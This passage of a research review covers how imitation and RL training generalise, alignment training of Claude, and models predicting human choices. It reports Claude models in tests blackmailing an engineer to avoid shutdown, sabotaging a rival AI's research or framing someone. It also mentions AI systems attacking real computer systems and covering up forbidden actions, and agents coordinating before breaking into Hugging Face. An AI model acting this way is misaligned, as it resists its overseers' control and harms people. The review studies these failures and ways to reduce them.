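RL trained under the same fixed rule, so the missing variety can't be the whole explanation. One plausible reason for RL's advantage is that it reinforces answers the model already gives, so it is less likely to overwrite the model's ability to follow instructions. RL also gives the model practice with its own mistakes, as DAgger does. A program checked each answer, and the model could see its earlier attempts and the program's comments when it tried again. RL raised accuracy under the new card rule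 by 0.5 percentage points with one check per problem and by 6.0 with ten.

When the cards were shown as images, SFT did worse than RL even under the rule it had trained on, and Chu and colleagues tried ten more settings without fixing this. SFT had not learned the original game properly in that task, so its failure on the variant is weaker evidence of poor generalisation.

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, dispute the general conclusion. They found that varying the instructions during SFT stopped models from relying on the shortcut, and that the models then handled unseen instructions well. Adding chain-of-thought demonstrations helped models solve harder problems than those in training, such as card games with five cards or larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on their benchmarks.

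This separates two remedies for brittleness that are usually treated as one. Varied data taught the model to pay attention to the rule, and copied reasoning helped it carry out a longer calculation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the explanation in the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to close the gap with RL.

### Reasoning learned from rewards alone

Today's models learned much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning rather than by copying people. DeepSeek's R1 and similar models learned to write long chains of thought by practising on problems with checkable answers, where they were rewarded for the final answer however they reached it.

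*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simple case. The model receives the shuffled links of two separate chains and a starting point, and has to name the last point of the chain containing the starting point. For example, given the links C→D, A→B, X→Y, B→C and Y→Z and the starting point A, the answer is D. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't always solve such problems in one step if the chains are long enough, but it can solve them by writing out the points along the way.

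The reward is 1 if the final point is right and 0 otherwise, so a model that wandered back and forth along the right chain for thousands of steps would still earn full reward if it ended at the right point. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that training leads a simplified single-layer transformer to follow the chain directly, link by link. The model can then handle longer chains than it trained on.

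However, enough of the training problems have to start near the end of a chain. Without these easy problems, the model stays practically unchanged even after training for a time exponential in the length of the chain, probably because success on a long problem gives almost no information about whether any particular step was good. Human students are also started on short problems, but the model doesn't need to be shown a solution.

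These results count against the idea that people must supply the thinking. A system can develop useful intermediate steps by itself if it can practise and someone can check its answers. But it needs a starting point. RL builds on pretrained models, which have been trained on a great deal of human writing, including worked solutions. When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT, every RL run failed, because the base model gave rambling answers that could not be scored. They note that this depends on the model, since DeepSeek found that it could skip SFT.

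Developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning (RL). *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* describes how DeepSeek and others run RL in several rounds. After each round, they collect the trained model's reasoning, fine-tune the original model on it, and start the next round from there. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) notes that applying RL directly to a base model typically takes tens of thousands of problems, hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that it never succeeds. Developers can then train other models to imitate the results, which takes relatively little compute.

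Rewarding outcomes also works only when someone can define the outcome. A policy rewarded for safe and punctual arrival might learn to drive very well past the school, but it would develop its own reasoning, which wouldn't show whether the human driver was watching the children or the camera. Conduct, too, often has no correct answer to check against, so developers have gone back to teaching by example and explanation.

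### Teaching a model why to behave well

Gudibande and colleagues found that copying style had one benefit. Their imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline certain requests as ChatGPT does. It is less clear whether good behaviour copied this way persists in situations unlike the training examples.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had this problem. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to the fact that nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model worked by itself with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from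 science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The team's main tests gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took it in 22% of cases on average. To lower this rate, the researchers trained on similar cases, generating thousands of dilemmas and keeping only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved acceptably. The rate fell only to 15%.

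The researchers then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The model's responses still refused the bait, but now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

The third approach used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked Claude for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs, suggests ways to speed up approval, and says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. The model being trained never has to act in these examples or resist a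 temptation of its own.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, acceptable behaviour only | about 30 | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | about 3 | 19% |

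Training on advice therefore matched the best result from training on test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit, which looked for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like cases, had the same weakness. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kinds of training. A developer who trains on the test can thus lose the ability to detect a problem that is still there.

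### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write large numbers of documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained a base model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. They also added fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, none of which were written to resemble the tests.

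Stories can describe what a character is thinking, which ordinary demonstrations of behaviour leave out. Training on a large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about psychological health. They showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a hard conversation, and described how it experienced the situation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

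When the team trained the model on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers about Claude's values, it remembered the constitution less well and made up more. But even after training on the original documents, the model described its own beliefs somewhat differently from "Claude's" beliefs, so it had not fully adopted the character.

To see whether the benefits would last, the team gave four versions of a smaller model the same further RL training. The versions trained on constitution documents started out better on tests of the constitution and on a light version of the audit, and they stayed ahead. So the gains from both the advice and the documents extended to separate audits, unlike the gains from cases resembling the test.

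### How much of the gain comes from the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The best evidence is the fall from 15% to 3%, because the assistant refused the bait in both sets of transcripts, and the result was similar when the sets were equal in size. But the transcripts with better reasons also showed better behaviour. In the sample response with ethical reasoning, the assistant decides to document the problem openly and raise it through proper channels. In the other sample, it mostly weighs up its assigned goals before declining to commit sabotage.

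It is similarly unclear which feature of the advice data helped. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. So training on discussions of ethical dilemmas did very little by itself, and the benefit depended on the quality of the responses. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations and the tone all at once, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

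In these datasets, "reasoning" also means the explanation that the user sees. The researchers had switched off Claude's private chain of thought, so the model was learning to give reasons for a course of action rather than copying a record of how someone reached it. Its reasoning in the tests still changed. Before the training, a model that chose blackmail acknowledged that its action could count as blackmail and went ahead because its goal was at stake. Afterwards, it went through its options one by one and accepted being decommissioned as a legitimate decision.

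More varied training data helped even when it contained no reasons. The team took ordinary safety training, in which users make harmful requests, and kept the requests the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model had no need to use. Misbehaviour in the tests then fell faster during RL. This resembles Lin and Zhang's result with varied prompts, so some of the benefit of the advice and the documents may also come from more diverse training data.

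### Evidence that such training generalises poorly

OpenAI has had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments that trained a model on documents about AIs behaving well or badly. Documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference in more realistic tests of conversation and independent work.

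The two companies used different documents and models, but the difference in later training may matter most. Anthropic followed its documents with RL on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so both stages encouraged the same kind of behaviour. Training for reasoning mainly rewards correct answers and does little to preserve the character a model learned from the documents. A more demanding test would be to train a model on Anthropic's documents, follow that with a long course of reasoning training, and then repeat the audits.

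Anthropic's researchers are also cautious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was published in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. In it, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By that time, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show only that teaching reasons worked better than demonstrations alone. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

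Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, the written reasoning of the strongest models will leave out more of the thinking behind their answers, so a student trained on it will have less of that thinking to copy.

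## Predicting people in situations the model has not seen

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained models to copy people or other experts so that the models would do a task well. A model can also be trained to predict what a person will choose, including their mistakes. Predicting a better decision than the person makes is then an error, so training the model to give correct answers can't replace data about people.

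Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, from the results of 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They rewrote the results as plain text in a dataset called Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. A typical record describes two slot machines, B and C, then lists which one the participant chose each time and how many points they won or lost. Other experiments test memory, or have participants choose between lotteries or pick the odd one out of three objects.

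Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by adding new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number and training only those. They computed the loss only on the participants' choices. Centaur is therefore a behavioural clone that predicts each choice from the instructions and everything that has happened in the experiment so far. Its training data contain no reasons for these choices except where an experiment happened to imply them.

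### New participants, cover stories and tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in Psych-101, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments outside the dataset. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per choice, so lower is better. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
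|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted better than they did in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the team had a cognitive model. The comparison puts the cognitive models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, and here they were tested on participants whose data had not been used to fit them.

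The three experiments used as tests were not equally new. In the first, people made the same kind of choices as in an experiment in the training data, but travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. The second added a third option to a slot machine task that Centaur was trained on with two. Psych-101 has no slot machine experiments with three options but has some with more, so the training data included both fewer and more options than the test. The cognitive model did little better on this test than guessing, which would score 1.10.

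Logical reasoning was the furthest of the three from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all such studies. Centaur beat Llama, so training on other choices helped, but no cognitive model was available for comparison. Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, where Llama and smaller models were less consistent. By the measure in the table, Centaur is not brittle, since it kept its lead over Llama in every new setting even without any record of what the participants were thinking.

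### Altered instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on the task description. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways. They removed the instructions in one version, kept only the sequence of choices in another, and in the third replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

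Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, both with the false instruction and with no instructions. Had it followed the false instruction, it would have predicted J every time and matched people badly. With only the sequence of choices left, it still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate choices. It makes some use of the context, since it predicted better with the original text in every case.

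*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* reports that people ignore irrelevant instructions and still do well at the task, but faithfully follow misleading ones. Centaur's good predictions without instructions are therefore weak evidence against it, and its response to the misleading instruction is stronger evidence.

Even so, the false order is an imperfect test, because the text that followed it still showed a real participant pressing other keys. Someone asked to predict that participant could sensibly conclude that she was ignoring the order. A fairer test would be to give new participants the altered instructions, record what they do, and check whether Centaur predicts it.

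Xie and Zhu (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when they gave it no task. They also tested the reverse by removing the record of earlier choices, and on other tasks Centaur then did worse than those models. A person's earlier choices are evidence about their next one, so using them is not a mistake in itself. But the instructions in Psych-101 always matched what people then did, so Centaur could often reach a low loss without relying much on the instructions. The same was possible for Chu and colleagues' card-playing models, because their rule never changed in training.

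O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that other critics found Centaur behaving in ways no person could, recalling far too many digits and responding with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such failures to the absence of even the most basic limits on human thinking. Training on a record of the participants' reasons would probably not have supplied these limits on memory and speed, because someone who forgets the ninth digit has no reason for forgetting it.

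### Running the model on its own choices

For the tests in the table, Centaur predicted each choice after seeing the participant's real earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, instead had Centaur take part in experiments itself, so its input included its own earlier choices.

One task had two slot machines. For 50 rounds the first paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds swapped without warning. People switch machines after several rounds. Given the record of a simple learning program playing this task, Centaur predicted the program's next choice better than Llama did. But when Centaur played for itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched, much like the copycat policies that Wen and colleagues found in simulated robots. Llama's switching was closer to the program's. Because the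 record came from a program, this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur's predictions with human data.

The second task, the horizon task, did use human data. Participants have either one or six free choices between two machines, and they explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as the cognitive model, but it did not show this difference when it played the task itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data, players must discover a sorting rule that changes without notice. Centaur kept to the old rule too long, or lost track of the right one, far more often than people do.

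Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices, with better results. In the horizon task it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and it gave the less familiar machine a bonus similar to the one people gave. In another task it reproduced the mixture of strategies found across a group of people, rather than only the average. For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues instead measured how the share of good choices changed over time. This difference explains only part of the disagreement, because the bonus is also a measure of exploration.

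### Turning an explanation into a theory that can be tested

Training a predictor on written reasons is one possible remedy, and it helped Lu and colleagues' shopping models. A written reason can also become a small program that makes predictions by itself.

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break a tie. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did.

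The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one of these, product A had positive ratings from the first and fourth experts, and product B from the second, third and fourth. The rule predicted B, but people chose A, which the most reliable expert had recommended. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the new formula fit people's choices as well as Centaur did. It is short enough to read, and anyone can work out what it predicts for a new pair of products.

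In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search. The team includes three of Centaur's authors, and the paper is the closest thing to a reply to the critics. Language models proposed competing theories as short programs, designed experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments on Centaur, and rewrote the theory that did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The table gives the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an option, calculated from the published squared errors.

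| Theory | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Best theory found using Centaur | 14 |
| Second theory found using Centaur | 18 |
| Two theories found using people | 13 |
| Take-the-best (decide by the most reliable rating that differs) | 33 |
| Tallying (count the ratings that favour each option) | 40 |

The theories found using people had an advantage because they came from these same ten experiments. Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places, but argue that it can still help to find theories because it only has to be right about the differences between competing theories. People then check the result.

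The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. It closely resembled a task in the training data, but used numerical ratings instead of positive or negative ones. Participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last, so copying earlier choices offered no advantage. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves far from Centaur's training data. This is sensible, but it means Centaur is least useful for predicting people where human data are scarcest.

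### Inferring a goal or a program from a few actions

Centaur's designers fitted one model to everybody. Another approach is to watch one person briefly and infer what is producing her actions. Like inverse reinforcement learning, inverse planning looks for the aim behind the actions, but it usually starts with a list of possible goals. For each goal g, a planner works out what someone pursuing it would do, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the goal after a series of observed actions:

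p(g | actions) ∝ p(g) · Π p(aᵢ | oᵢ, g)

The first factor is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The product measures how well the goal explains each action aᵢ given the situation oᵢ. If the goal is right, it should still apply on a new street or in a new building, where the planner can work out a new route. But somebody has to supply the list of goals and a planner that plans like a person, and running the planner for every goal is slow.

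In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain a person's actions with a short computer program instead of a goal. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then going, so an observer needn't work out a person's beliefs and desires. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write many Python programs that could explain the observed actions. ROTE then weights the programs using the same formula, with a program in place of g, and uses them to predict the next action.

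In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. Under one program, the robot puts toys away in the bedroom, and under another, it puts them on chairs in the living room. Both programs predict that it will pick up the toy, so their weights stay equal. The robot then puts the toy on a chair, which only the second program predicted.

To allow for noise, ROTE assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides ε evenly among the other actions. If ε is 0.1 and there are 19 possible actions, the chair program gave this action a probability of 0.9, and the bedroom program gave it 0.1/18, or about 0.0056. The chair program is now 162 times as likely as the bedroom program, and ROTE can predict where the next toy will go.

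In the opening example of the school street, the programs "slow at a 30 sign", "slow for children" and "slow for a camera" would all predict the driver's behaviour equally well. If they started with equal weights, their weights would stay equal, and ROTE would give a one-in-three chance that she slows for children where the limit is 50. That fairly reflects what the recordings show. A language model is also unlikely to propose a program that slows for a bakery awning. ROTE can't recover her reason from ambiguous data, but its predictions can show that several reasons remain possible.

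Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, where an agent has six possible actions. Some agents were programs that followed scripts such as patrolling the walls, and the others were people asked to carry out the same scripts. The table shows each method's best accuracy when predicting ten actions ahead.

| Method | Scripted agents (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52 | 33 |
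| Language model predicting actions directly | 34 | 18 |
| Inverse planning with a language model | 20 | 16 |

Guessing would score about 17%, so only ROTE clearly beat chance at predicting people. It also beat a behavioural clone trained on about 900 recordings. When predicting one action ahead, ROTE was about as accurate as human observers overall, but better on repetitive scripts and worse on scripts with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

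ROTE was given 20 steps of an agent's behaviour in one grid and then predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid, without revising its programs. Its accuracy fell, but it still did better than every other method, including the clone. These agents were all scripted, so short programs did produce their behaviour. Jha and colleagues did not report the same test with people, and even their human participants were following scripts. The result supports inferring the process behind behaviour when that process is simple, but does not show how well this works for a driver acting for several reasons at once.

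### Adding search to imitation in games

Games offer a better test with real people, because millions of recorded games exist and planning matters. Maia, a chess program, predicts human moves by imitation alone. It has separate versions for players of different strength, each trained on about 10 million games. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly worse than those players except in the fastest games, where the players have little time to think.

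Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a short search to Maia and to a similar program for Go. The search looks ahead to see where each move leads, but it pays a penalty for straying from human habits. It looks for a policy π that maximises, approximately,

expected reward − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here τ is the imitation policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from it. The program plays exactly as the imitator would when λ is very large, and plays whatever the search rates highest when λ is near zero. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted correctly with the best setting for each group.

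| Players | Imitation only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 |

The gains are small, but in chess they are larger for stronger players, as one would expect if stronger players calculate further ahead. Too much search made predictions worse. At the weakest penalty tested, accuracy for players rated 1100 fell to 47.4%.

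Jacob and colleagues also used each version of Maia to predict players stronger than those it had been trained on. Search improved these predictions even more than those for familiar players. This is fairly direct evidence that adding a planning process helps a copied policy predict unfamiliar people, although the positions and rules were still those of ordinary chess. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) also found that search improved predictions for players rated 2300 and above. Its chess program, Allie, learned to predict how long people think before a move, with a correlation of about 0.70.

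Search improved playing strength much more than it improved prediction. In both chess and Go, the imitator with search won more than 85% of games against the imitator alone, at settings where it also predicted human moves better. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, a program with a strong penalty scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator but only matched it at predicting human moves.

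None of these programs were trained on players' thoughts. The engineers built the planning into them, which was possible because the rules of chess determine exactly what each move leads to. Nobody has such rules for what a pedestrian or another driver will do next.

### Brain recordings

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal states with the brain activity of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a scanner. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's did. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny. Its correlation was about 0.007 higher, and the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the model's layers.

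Centaur was not trained on the scans, so the experiment shows that training on choices can make a model's internal states more like brain activity. The proposal to use brain data as process supervision depends on the reverse, that training on brain activity improves behaviour. Kapitonova and Ball tested this only for reaching movements, with recordings from macaques. Researchers could test it for human choices by adding the scans to Centaur's training and checking whether it then switches slot machines when people do.

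## Testing whether the content of the thoughts matters

A policy that improves after training on thoughts may have learned from their content, or it may only have benefited from extra text in a regular format. An experimenter can test this by training on wrong thoughts and checking whether the policy still improves. A separate question is whether the thoughts a trained system writes affect its actions. For example, the robot policies trained with reasoning dropout benefited from reasoning traces during training, then acted without writing any.

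Earlier training experiments gave mixed results. Lampinen and colleagues' agents did not benefit from explanations drawn from other rooms. In Ruan and colleagues' study, however, thoughts mixed with unrelated passages produced most of the improvement on competition mathematics.

### Mazes paired with the wrong search

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find routes through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. The expert was A*, a search program that keeps a list of squares it could explore next. It always picks the square with the lowest value of

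f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of rows and columns still to cross. The trace is a log of every square that A* lists or explores, with its g and h. The model reads the maze, writes a log and then writes the route.

Some models trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct route and a log of the search for that route. Others trained on the same mazes and routes, but with the logs shuffled so that each one recorded a flawless search of a different maze. Another model trained on the routes without any logs.

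The table gives the percentage of correct routes. Corridor mazes have exactly one path between any two open squares. Random-wall mazes have walls on 30% to 50% of their squares. Caves have open chambers and loops, and none of the models trained on them.

| Training mazes | Logs | Corridor mazes | Random-wall mazes | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
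| Corridor | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

On familiar corridor mazes, models trained on swapped logs did slightly better than models trained on correct ones, and both did far better than models trained on routes alone. The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the random-wall experiment with different starting weights and a different shuffle.

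The largest difference is in the caves, where the random-wall model scored 95.4% with swapped logs and 62.1% with correct ones. The gap was just as wide on the random-wall mazes that both models had trained on, although Valmeekam and colleagues present the cave result as better generalisation. The model with correct logs had learned the original task less well, and its score did not drop in the caves. The corridor models did poorly on random walls with either kind of log.

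Mistakes in the logs the models write may explain part of the gap. A model trained on swapped logs only has to write a well-formed log, while one trained on correct logs has to get each square right for the maze it is given, and one mistake can make everything after it wrong. Across all test mazes, 31% of the logs from the random-wall model trained on correct logs were malformed, compared with 4% from the model trained on swapped logs.

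A model trained on correct logs solved a smaller share of mazes when they needed longer logs than it had seen in training, whereas A* would solve mazes of any length. In this smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 corridor mazes with correct logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of mazes that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. They do not report the same test for a model trained on swapped logs.

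They also varied the share of swapped logs. Accuracy fell to 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% with a quarter, half and three quarters of the logs swapped, but with every log swapped it matched or exceeded the accuracy with none swapped. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on a mixture can't predict whether a log will fit the maze, so it can't rely on the logs or learn to ignore them. If the same is true of human commentary, a partly wrong set of explanations could be worse than a uniformly irrelevant one.

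### Why irrelevant traces might help

One possible explanation is that a long log lets the model do more computation before it commits to a route, whatever the log contains, because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Another is that a consistent format makes the whole output easier to learn.

Swapped logs also contain true information about mazes in general. These networks started with random weights, so they first had to learn that square (3, 4) is next to square (3, 5). They could learn this from a search of any maze, and a log has far more examples of it than a route does.

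This last explanation fits the results for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model that had already learned about numbers and grids. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 corridor mazes, with the logs written in English. When trained on routes alone, it reached 99.7% accuracy on familiar mazes. On an unfamiliar type with long corridors, it scored 99.3% with correct logs, 78.2% with routes alone and 76.6% with swapped logs. In caves, the corresponding scores were 53.4%, 61.5% and 38.1%. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their main experiment, but in this one swapped logs did worse than correct logs on every maze type and did not meaningfully improve on routes alone.

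### Arithmetic with many steps

A follow-up study by a team that included two of the same researchers found clearer evidence that content matters. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial school maths problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs of each type in a manatee, in random order and mixed with irrelevant facts. It asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22.

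The training problems needed up to 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. Always answering 0 would score about 15%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
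| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces, and on long problems both were close to useless. The 81.7% average is high only because most of the problems in that column were short. With swapped traces, the model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably by doing the whole calculation internally. Extra text alone didn't help either, since scrambling every sentence lowered the average to 66.6%.

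Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did no harm, although none of the scrambled traces passed the checker. The model could probably do the first step or two internally and write out the rest. A trace can therefore fail a strict validity test and still contain most of the useful calculation.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those in the mazes because harder arithmetic problems need more steps in sequence, whereas the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same size. A network can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down. On this account, the content of a trace matters most when a task has more dependent steps than the model can do internally.

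The content of the thoughts should matter little in tasks that consist mainly of looking something up. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small language models to answer questions about a passage, using traces that named the type of question and the relevant fact. In the incorrect traces, both were wrong. Models trained on correct traces outscored those trained on incorrect ones in four of seven comparisons across three datasets, and outscored those trained on answers alone in only two. On questions about who worked where and when, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 63.9% with incorrect traces and 52.9% with correct ones, but a model with 8 billion scored 79.3% with incorrect traces and 82.0% with correct ones.

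### Structure against content

Researchers working on long chains of thought often frame the dispute as one between structure and content. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) take one side in the subtitle of *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces by the reasoning model QwQ, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

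| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training on traces | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Wrong answers and wrong digits did little harm until every digit was random, but putting the steps out of order removed the whole benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns how steps follow from one another and is mostly unaffected by errors within them.

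The test with random digits is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the right digit is 7 and 70% of digits are replaced by a random one from 0 to 9. The trace still shows a 7 with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability only 0.07. A model that learns to write the most likely digit will still write 7. When all digits are random, each has a probability of 0.1, so the model cannot learn which one is right. This would explain why the score collapses only at that point. The benchmarks are also small. One has 30 problems, so a single answer changes its score by 3.3 points.

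Replacing the steps with ones from other problems hurt performance, while the similar swap in the mazes helped. Each swapped maze log was still coherent, although it belonged to another maze. Li and colleagues instead mixed steps from many problems, so a trace might contain a "Case 2" with no first case. They did not test giving each problem one whole trace from another problem.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) adds a third factor, how close the traces are to what the model would write itself. It reports that traces by a language model that end in wrong answers can train a model better than correct traces written by people. This supports the suspicion that QwQ's traces beat the volunteers' solutions in Du and colleagues' comparison partly because QwQ and the trained model belong to the same family. It also means that comparing human and machine thoughts doesn't isolate the quality of the thinking.

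### Right answers with wrong reasoning

People who read traces as evidence need to know more than whether the traces help in training. Puduppully and colleagues mention that METR and Redwood Research recently relied on reading agents' traces to investigate how OpenAI's agents coordinated before they broke into Hugging Face.

A model trained only on correct traces can still reach a right answer through an invalid trace. In the arithmetic experiment, the trace was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. In more than half of the invalid traces on the hardest problems, a reader could not find an error without checking the trace against the problem.

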